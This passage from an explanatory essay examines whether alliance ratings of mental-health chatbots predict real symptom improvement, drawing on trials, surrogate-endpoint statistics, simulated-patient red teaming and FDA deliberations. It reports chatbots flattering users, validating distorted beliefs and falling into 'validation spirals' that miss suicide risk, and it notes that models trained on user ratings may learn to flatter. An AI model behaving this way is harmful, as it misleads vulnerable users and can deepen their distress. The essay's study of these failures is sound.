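*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes another trial, in which the lack of benefit was more definite. Researchers enrolled 400 Americans from racial and ethnic minorities who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative chatbot, and the other half got a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on anxiety (GAD-7) and 0.23 points lower on depression (PHQ-9), and neither difference was significant. The confidence intervals make it unlikely that the chatbot reduced anxiety by more than about 0.8 points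 or depression by more than about 1.1.

But this trial may not be an example of people feeling connected without improving. Yesil's summary includes no ratings of satisfaction or alliance, so it provides no evidence that users felt connected to the chatbot. The chatbot was also probably not meant as therapy. It is almost certainly Rosie, which answers mothers' health questions, because the trial closely matches the University of Maryland study in FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*. The entry criteria Yesil lists don't include depression or anxiety, so many participants may have had little room to improve.

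Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in the pilot study *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, found that users' anxiety and stress fell significantly over three months. But the changes did not differ significantly from those in a comparison group that joined a book club. Without that group, the chatbot would have looked successful. The pilot was too small to settle whether Rosie helps, and both groups had few symptoms to begin with.

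### Comfort that fades

Talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people felt less lonely after talking to a companion than after watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did.

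Relief after each conversation does not necessarily lead to lasting improvement. Suppose the woman's dread falls from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale every time she talks to her chatbot in the evening, and is back at 7 by morning. If she rates her dread in the app before and after each conversation, the ratings will show a 3-point improvement every night for a month, but a researcher who asks her only on the first and last mornings will find no change.

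Longer experiments on AI companions have had mixed results. The same review describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned peer. The comparison was not quite fair, because people with a human partner had briefly met that partner in person, and the AI may not have remembered earlier conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

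Results were better in a six-week study in the review, where college students who used a wellness-oriented companion had higher emotional and general well-being than students who didn't get the app. The app's focus on well-being rather than company alone may matter, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

None of these experiments strictly establishes that chatbots provide only short-lived comfort. That would require measuring the same people's distress before and after conversations and again weeks later, with a control group.

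### Dependence and time with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on dependence, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The kind of chatbot people were assigned made no clear difference, but those who chose to use it most were worse off. The team included researchers from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

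The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked). Everyone was supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and on average they used it for only slightly longer.

The study had four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. None differed significantly between the conditions. The first version of the paper by Fang and colleagues, from March 2025, reported some differences that were not significant in the revised analysis. Articles from that time may still cite those differences.

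People who used the chatbot more than they had to did consistently worse in every condition. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially drawn to it were more emotionally dependent on it and reported more problematic use. The bond items in alliance questionnaires measure something close to trust and liking, so feelings that would raise an alliance score can accompany dependence.

Fang and colleagues' results don't show that chatbots make people lonely or dependent. Nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, so there is no way to tell how participants would have felt after a month without one. As in the Kai trial, lonely people may also have had more reason to talk. Heavy use and problematic use overlap by definition, so some correlation between them is unavoidable.

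Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being on average. But people who used them for companionship had lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. People with small social networks also had lower well-being, and the paper found no sign that chatbot companionship made up for a lack of friends.

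Unhappy people may be more likely to look for company, so studies that follow people over time are more informative. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This is a mediation analysis, so it needs the same assumptions as the one in the Kai trial. A breakup, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and keep talking to a chatbot.

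Loneliness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier. This would be the opposite of face-to-face therapy, where relief and alliance strengthen each other.

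### Bond and task agreement on Reddit

People also describe their relationships with chatbots unprompted, in online posts. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) used a language model to search 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, written between November 2022 and August 2025. They found 5,126 posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support. Other models labeled whether each post described a strong or weak bond, whether the AI fitted the user's tasks and goals, and whether the user felt positive or negative about the AI.

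Aghakhani and Rezapour used Cramér's V to measure how closely these labels went together. It runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). For two labels with two values each, the formula is

*V* = √(χ² / *n*),

where *n* is the number of posts and χ² measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the labels were unrelated. For bond, that is √(12.66 / 855) = 0.12.

To give a sense of these numbers, the last two columns of the table assume that half of the posts were positive and half described a good fit or strong bond:

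| Part of the alliance | Posts | Cramér's V | Positive posts if fit or bond was good | Positive posts if it was poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task agreement | 2,414 | 0.93 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Goal agreement | 1,954 | 0.79 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 | 56% | 44% |

Posts that described the AI as a good fit for the user's tasks were almost always positive, while a strong bond made little difference. Task agreement also mattered more than bond in web programs, but by much less (0.25 versus 0.12).

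The gap on Reddit is probably so large because of how the researchers defined the labels. The model labeled task agreement based on whether the AI was helping with things like reflection, coping or journaling. People who think an AI is helping them will nearly always feel positive about it, so the 0.93 comes close to comparing two versions of the same judgment. Neither label measures whether anyone's symptoms improved, and Aghakhani and Rezapour warn against reading the posts as evidence of benefit or harm.

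The result for bond is more surprising, because one would expect people who feel understood by an AI to like it. This may be partly because some people resented how attached they had become. Posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings often described addiction or emotional dependence. The people who wrote them would rate their bond with the chatbot highly on a questionnaire, even if they wished they could stop using it.

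Companionship and requests for reassurance were among the uses that more often came with negative feelings. Reassurance can keep anxiety going. If the woman asks her chatbot every evening whether her colleagues think she is incompetent, and it assures her they don't, her anxiety drops at once. She learns to ask again for the same relief, and never learns that she could have tolerated the doubt. Some Reddit users described this kind of loop.

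About half of all the posts mentioned some risk or limitation, and dependence was the most common. People may be more likely to post when things are going unusually well or badly, so this doesn't mean half of users have problems.

### Flattery and warmth without technique

A chatbot can also earn high ratings by telling people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the woman says that a colleague looked at his phone while she was speaking, so he must despise her. A flattering chatbot agrees that he was disrespectful and praises her for staying calm. A therapist using CBT might ask why else he could have looked at his phone. The flattering reply will probably feel more supportive in the moment, but it confirms the belief that makes her dread the meetings.

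Making chatbots warmer may make this problem worse. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more likely to flatter users, particularly those who had revealed a vulnerability. It also cites a study that linked sustained exposure to flattering AI with lower satisfaction with human company. People in that study came to prefer the AI's advice to advice from those close to them. If these findings hold, the users who most need a second opinion may be satisfied with the chatbot's advice and especially unlikely to get another.

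Developers don't always catch this before release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model after users complained that it validated them too much. Vecchione and colleagues note that OpenAI later acknowledged it had not considered the risk a reason to hold back the launch.

Friendly language can also make it easier for people to forget that they are talking to a machine. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who regularly used generative AI for emotional support, through diaries, interviews and 75 chat transcripts. The AI's replies were consistently personalized, positive and persuasive. This seemed to build trust but also to discourage people from remembering that the AI was a machine trained to converse.

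Besides offering warmth, a therapist chooses a method, adapts it to the patient and sometimes disagrees with her. Volpato and colleagues cite interview studies in which users thought that generative AI could not lead a therapeutic process. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations in which people sought emotional support from its chatbot, Claude. People's messages became more positive as the conversations went on, and Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons, such as discouraging self-harm. The more positive tone is good evidence of comfort, but a person could also sound happier after hearing only agreement.

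Users may not notice when a chatbot lacks therapeutic technique. In the experiment with three Farsi chatbots, users found the version without therapy instructions no less empathetic than the others. Even task agreement reflects only the user's opinion of the method, and someone who has never had CBT may not recognize a badly chosen exercise.

### Comfort as a benefit

The loneliest students gained the most from Kai, which is evidence against the idea that lonely people are always the ones at risk. Loneliness rose slightly among Clare users, but without a control group we can't tell whether Clare affected this. Kai's results may differ from those of the companion chatbots because Kai uses people's attention to teach exercises from therapy, but no study has compared them directly.

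One can also argue that comfort is worthwhile even when it doesn't reduce symptoms. People don't usually judge a phone call with a friend by whether it lowers a PHQ-9 score six weeks later. Likewise, a chatbot that makes 28 evenings easier has helped its user, even if she is as anxious as before at the end of the month. For someone with a long illness or a recent loss, that comfort may be most of what anyone could offer.

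Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. One had stopped going to therapy because of the cost, another worked from home and had little contact with other people, and several didn't want to burden their friends. Participants valued having somewhere to talk at any hour without being judged, though one wished for a person to talk to instead. Many worried about dependence or one-sided validation but kept using the chatbots because the alternatives were worse or didn't exist.

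For people in this position, it makes more sense to compare a chatbot with an evening alone than with a good therapist, and the chatbot might well be better than being alone. But the same conversation could be a loss for someone who would otherwise have called her sister, even if it felt just as good. An alliance score would be the same in both cases, so researchers also have to ask what the chatbot is replacing.

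Comforting people is a weaker justification for a chatbot when they use it as a treatment. A person with severe depression who feels better for an hour every evening may put off seeing a doctor, and the better the chatbot is at comforting her, the longer she may wait. The researchers who tested Kai, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think conversational AI is probably best suited to early intervention or to use alongside other care. In either role, somebody has to notice when comfort is no longer enough, and they can't judge that from how fond the user is of the chatbot.

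## What an alliance score can show in an evaluation

A company can collect alliance ratings from a hundred chatbot users in two weeks. Finding out whether the chatbot reduces depression takes longer and requires a control group and many more people, so the company may be tempted to use the ratings instead of measuring symptoms. Alliance would then be a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters, on the assumption that a treatment's effect on the measure predicts its effect on the outcome.

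Regulators accept lower blood pressure as a surrogate for fewer strokes when they approve drugs, because many trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. But a treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts an outcome without improving the outcome itself. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths compared with a placebo.

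### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. It is usually stated as four conditions, which for a chatbot would be:

1. The chatbot changes alliance.
2. The chatbot changes symptoms.
3. Alliance predicts symptoms.
4. Alliance accounts for the chatbot's whole effect on symptoms.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose researchers compare two treatments and fit the equation

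symptoms = *a* + *b* × alliance + *c* × treatment,

where "treatment" is 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. Alliance accounts for the whole effect only if *c* is zero. In other words, two people with the same alliance should do equally well whichever treatment they got.

Most chatbot trials can't test how much of a chatbot's effect comes from alliance, because people on a waitlist have no chatbot to rate. The Therabot trial shows that a chatbot can change symptoms, and the correlation of 0.18 in the CanRelax study is weak evidence that alliance predicts symptoms. But neither study can measure alliance's share of the effect.

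The XiaoE trial can, because all three of its groups rated an alliance. After a week, depression had fallen more with the e-book than with Xiaoai, although the two groups' alliance scores were nearly equal, so *c* was probably not zero in that comparison.

Hardly any surrogate in medicine passes Prentice's test perfectly, and no trial can prove that *c* is exactly zero. Statisticians therefore often use a less strict standard and ask how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome.

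### Comparing people and comparing treatments

The CanRelax correlation compares people who used the same app, so it is an individual-level association. For alliance to be a surrogate for symptom improvement, there must also be a trial-level association, meaning that treatments that raise alliance more also reduce symptoms more.

Alliance ratings can predict which of a chatbot's users improve most, even if raising those ratings doesn't help anyone improve. Suppose a company adds small talk to its chatbot, which raises every user's alliance rating by half a point but doesn't change how much anyone's symptoms improve. The correlation between alliance and improvement stays the same, because the differences between users' ratings haven't changed.

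To measure a trial-level association, researchers collect many trials, plot each one's difference in symptoms against its difference in alliance, and see how closely the points follow a line. Chatbot research has too few suitable trials for that. Eight comparisons from randomized trials of chatbots and online programs give a rough idea:

| Comparison | Alliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving program with or without weekly emails | Higher with emails | Better with emails |
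| XiaoE or e-book | Higher with XiaoE | Depression fell about 1.0 point more with XiaoE |
| Selfapy with or without phone calls | Higher with calls | About the same |
| Group therapy or online program for tinnitus | Higher in group therapy | No significant difference |
| E-book or Xiaoai | About the same | Depression fell about 1.5 points more with the e-book |
| Kai or group therapy | About the same | Anxiety improved about 2.2 points more with Kai |
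| Woebot or online group therapy for teenagers | About the same | About the same |
| AI or human feedback in online CBT | About the same | About the same |

Outcomes differed in two of the four comparisons where alliance differed, and in two of the four where it didn't. So knowing whether two treatments differed in alliance wouldn't have helped predict whether their outcomes differed. When both differed, the treatment with the stronger alliance had better outcomes, but that happened only twice. The table shows that nobody has established a trial-level association, but it can't rule one out because several of these trials were too small to detect modest differences.

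### A redesign that raises alliance

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a better memory of earlier conversations, and alliance scores rise by half a standard deviation. That would be a large improvement, bigger than the increase in bond that Bickmore and colleagues got by making their exercise coach warmer.

If the whole CanRelax correlation of 0.18 were causal, symptoms would improve by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 standard deviations. On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, that is roughly half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, a trial needs about

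*n* = 2 × (2.80 / *d*)²

people in each group. The numbers for this redesign are:

| What the trial measures | Expected difference (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.50 | 63 |
| Symptoms, if the whole correlation is causal | 0.09 | About 1,940 |
| Symptoms, if half of it is causal | 0.045 | About 7,750 |

A trial of alliance could therefore be about 30 times smaller than a trial of symptoms, even on the most generous assumption about causation. This makes alliance an attractive surrogate, but a risky one, because almost no company will run the larger trial to check whether symptoms improve.

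The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.18. If it were 0.35, the top of the CanRelax confidence interval, the redesign would improve symptoms by 0.175 standard deviations, and about 510 people per group would be enough to detect this improvement. If it were at the bottom of the interval, the redesign would have no effect on symptoms.

The redesign could also affect symptoms in ways unrelated to alliance. For example, users might enjoy the chatbot's memory so much that they reminisce with it instead of doing some of their exercises. If that worsened symptoms by 0.10 standard deviations, the net effect would be slightly harmful, but the small trial would still show a better alliance.

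A company also couldn't plausibly get a large benefit from improving alliance alone. Therabot users' depression scores fell by 3.5 points more than those of people on the waitlist, or about 0.58 standard deviations. If raising alliance by one standard deviation improved outcomes by 0.18 standard deviations, a redesign would have to raise alliance by about 3.2 standard deviations to match that. One standard deviation was 0.71 points among CanRelax users, so the average rating would have to rise by 2.3 points. That would take Therabot's average from 3.59 to 5.9, above the scale's maximum of 5.

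### Good and bad uses of the score

Alliance ratings are more useful for finding out what is wrong with a chatbot than for showing that it works. A team that sees low ratings for task agreement, such as Woebot's, could explain the exercises better or offer different ones. The team needs the separate scores to notice this problem, because the total can be fairly good even when the task score is low.

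A team might also use alliance ratings to spot users who are about to leave. In face-to-face therapy, patients with a weaker alliance are somewhat more likely to drop out. But Clare users who left early had given higher first ratings than those who stayed, so a company that sent reminders only to users with low ratings could miss most of those who leave. Each team would need to check its own data to see which ratings predict dropout.

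Researchers also need alliance scores to study how chatbots help, for example whether people who find an exercise sensible are more likely to try it at work. They would still measure symptoms as the outcome and use alliance scores to help explain any change in them.

Claiming that a chatbot is effective requires evidence beyond alliance. Vecchione and colleagues add that therapists have obligations that rapport can't replace, including using clinical judgment and being willing to challenge patterns that keep someone distressed. A user can report a strong alliance with a chatbot that doesn't use clinical judgment or challenge those patterns.

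Ranking products by their average alliance score is no better a guide to how well they work. Therabot (3.59) would rank below Wysa (3.64) and Clare (3.76), although only Therabot's ratings come from a trial in which users improved more than a control group. The e-book about depression would rank above all three, because its score of 50.4 out of 60 equals 4.2 on the same five-point scale.

### What happens when developers aim for a high score

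Once a team uses alliance scores to choose between versions of a chatbot, the scores become less informative, because the team will keep whatever raises them. Bond is probably the easiest part of the score to raise, as it was with Bickmore and colleagues' exercise coach. With a generative chatbot, a developer can add warmth by changing a sentence in its instructions. Raising task agreement takes more work, because the exercises have to suit the user's problem.

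The CanRelax numbers show how a total score can favor the wrong version. Suppose one new version of the app is warmer and raises bond by half a standard deviation, while another explains its exercises better and raises task agreement by half a standard deviation. If the correlations with later distress were wholly causal, the results would be:

| | Warmer version | Version with better explanations |
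|---|---|---|
| Rise in bond (points) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Rise in task agreement (points) | 0 | 0.38 |
| Rise in total alliance (points) | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Expected improvement in distress (standard deviations) | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The warmer version scores higher on total alliance because bond ratings vary more, so an increase of half a standard deviation in bond adds more points to the total. But users would benefit twice as much from better explanations as from more warmth.

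A team can also raise the score without improving the conversations. It could have the chatbot ask the survey questions, ask them right after a comforting chat, or survey only people who still use the app after a month. If the team trains a language model directly on users' ratings, the model may learn to flatter users.

A bond can still be desirable. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's creators, told an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that users can be expected to bond with mental health tools, but that a well-designed tool should direct that bond toward treatment rather than companionship. A team could follow that advice by keeping bond at a decent level and choosing between versions of a chatbot by task agreement and, where possible, symptoms.

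### Simulated patients

Some researchers now test chatbots on simulated patients, who are cheaper than real ones and can't be harmed. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli, Bickmore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for red teaming, which means probing an AI for dangerous behavior before people use it. The team ran 369 sessions between six AI therapists, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder.

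A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, plays each patient. When the AI therapist sends a message, the model interprets it in light of the patient's beliefs and then updates ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, each on a scale of 1 to 5. It writes down why the ratings changed and picks a way of coping, such as changing the subject, before replying.

After each session, a language model playing the patient fills in the Working Alliance Inventory. It also generates the events of the patient's following week, including whether the patient relapsed, quit therapy or attempted suicide. Before the next session, it completes a questionnaire about recovery.

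Language models playing the same patient, using the same transcripts, produce both the alliance ratings and the outcomes. A correlation between the two might only mean that the models had learned from psychology texts that patients who like their therapists tend to get better.

Steenstra and colleagues checked their simulated patients in two ways. First, they had the patients fill in clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the traits they had assigned. The match was close, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness, but this mainly shows that the model follows its instructions. Second, nine psychology professionals and graduate students rated how realistic the patients were, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Neither check compares the simulated alliance ratings with real patients' ratings or later outcomes.

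The same paper reports a similar gap in research on human actors who play patients, where no studies have shown that assessments with these actors can predict deterioration or other harm. It argues that actors aren't really affected by the conversation. A language model playing a patient isn't a real patient either, even if it carefully tracks a hopelessness score.

Simulations are more convincing when they reveal behavior that is bad in itself. Steenstra and colleagues found AI therapists that validated delusions and failed to respond properly to suicide risk. Developers should fix these failures even without evidence that they correlate with outcomes.

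In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) looked for problems that build up over a conversation. They tested three open-source mental health chatbots that had given appropriate crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases when a user mentioned suicide directly. In longer simulated conversations, all three missed indirect signs. The most common problem was a "validation spiral," in which the chatbot kept telling an increasingly hopeless user that their feelings were understandable and never offered another perspective. Each reply sounded kind, so a user might well rate the bond highly.

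Three mental health practitioners who read examples of this pattern agreed that it was concerning. But the simulation can't show that validation made anyone more hopeless. The software selected the simulated patient's behavior at each turn, including whether to express more distress, and searched for conversations that went wrong. Chandra and colleagues also programmed the patients to become less distressed and more trusting after empathic replies, so part of any link between trust and relief comes from that programming.

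Researchers could test whether simulated alliance ratings predict outcomes for real users by running simulations with chatbots that have already been through randomized trials. If the simulated ratings predicted which chatbots had reduced symptoms most, that would be a reason to trust such ratings for new chatbots. As a smaller step, researchers could have a language model rate alliance from real users' transcripts, then compare its ratings with the users' own ratings and their later symptoms.

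### What regulators ask for

When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression on November 6, 2025, its members did not list alliance among the evidence they wanted. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted better comparison groups than waitlists and endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, a depression symptom questionnaire. They named functional outcomes (how well people manage in daily life), patient-reported measures, and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem.

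Alliance could count as a patient-reported measure, but the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee seemed more worried about people becoming too close to a chatbot than not close enough. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists unhealthy one-sided relationships with chatbots among the risks, and notes that how engagement, adherence, symptoms and outcomes are related "may not be well understood."

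The FDA's briefing for the meeting, the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), describes what the agency looks for in trials of digital mental health devices. Researchers should choose their endpoints in advance, and these should represent clinically meaningful improvements. Because many people in mental health studies improve on a placebo, the control group typically gets a sham or alternative program that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element.

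Professional bodies also asked for stronger evidence. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for stricter requirements before and after a product goes on sale. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Jacobson presented the Therabot results at the same meeting, so the disagreement may be about how much a single waitlist-controlled trial can prove.

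Since then, the FDA has asked for ideas but hasn't set a standard. In August 2026 it published the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that explicitly isn't guidance and sets no expectations for evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the paper proposes testing devices on benchmarks first and then confirming the results clinically, for example with standardized patients or prospective studies. It asks the public which endpoints and sample sizes to use. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

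Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA may not require a prospective study in every case. Without one, the evaluation of a therapy chatbot would rely heavily on simulated patients or actors playing patients. Nobody should treat their ratings as outcomes without the kind of validation described above.

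Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, is more specific about outcomes. Its ACCESS payment program uses PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores to measure success in treating depression and anxiety, according to DistilINFO. Mondaq's *ACCESS Granted* explains that Medicare withholds half of the payment until the end of the year, and that providers can recover all of it if at least half of their patients reach the target. A warm relationship without improved scores does not count toward that target.

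But these targets have no control group, and some patients would reach them without any treatment. A provider could also do well on them by enrolling people who are likely to recover anyway.

Many chatbots face none of these requirements because their makers sell them as wellness products rather than medical devices. At the FDA meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that products like Ash can remain low-risk under existing rules. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by an app company, reports that none of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

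### A better study

To test how useful alliance scores are, a study could randomly assign people with depression to a therapy chatbot or a comparison chatbot for 12 weeks. The comparison chatbot would have the same look, reminders and friendly tone, but it would talk about the user's day without teaching any therapy exercises. Unlike a waitlist, it would give the control group a chatbot to rate, and both groups would get the same attention and hope that come with a new app.

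| What to measure | When | What it helps rule out or reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Before first use, and again after the first session | Hopeful people rating everything more favorably |
| Symptoms | At the start, just before every alliance rating, at week 12 and three months later | Early improvement causing the high rating |
| Bond, task and goal agreement, separately | Weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 | A strong bond hiding doubts about the exercises |
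| Use of the chatbot, and exercises done outside it | Every week | Whether alliance leads to practice or only to more messages |
| Dependence and time spent with other people | At the start, week 4, week 12 and three months later | Comfort that comes at a cost |
| Reasons for stopping | When someone stops | Whether people left because they were better or disappointed |

Participants should fill in the questionnaires outside the chatbot, so they are less likely to answer out of politeness. A clinician could also interview them at week 12 without knowing which chatbot they used or how they rated it.

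The researchers should choose one main analysis in advance. A good choice would be to test whether task agreement in week 2 predicts symptoms in week 12 among people using the therapy chatbot, after adjusting for expectations, symptoms at the start, and symptoms in week 2. The CanRelax analysis lacked the last adjustment.

If about 250 people in each group answered the final questionnaires, researchers could detect both a correlation of 0.18 within the therapy group and a difference in symptoms of 0.25 standard deviations between the groups. They would have to keep in touch with people who stop using the chatbot. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA committee that people stay more engaged in trials when they have some human contact. Staff could phone participants about missing questionnaires, as long as both groups got the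 same number of calls.

One such trial would still provide only one or two data points for a trial-level comparison. If other teams used the same questionnaires on the same schedule, researchers could combine the trials and test whether the chatbots that increased alliance most also improved symptoms most.
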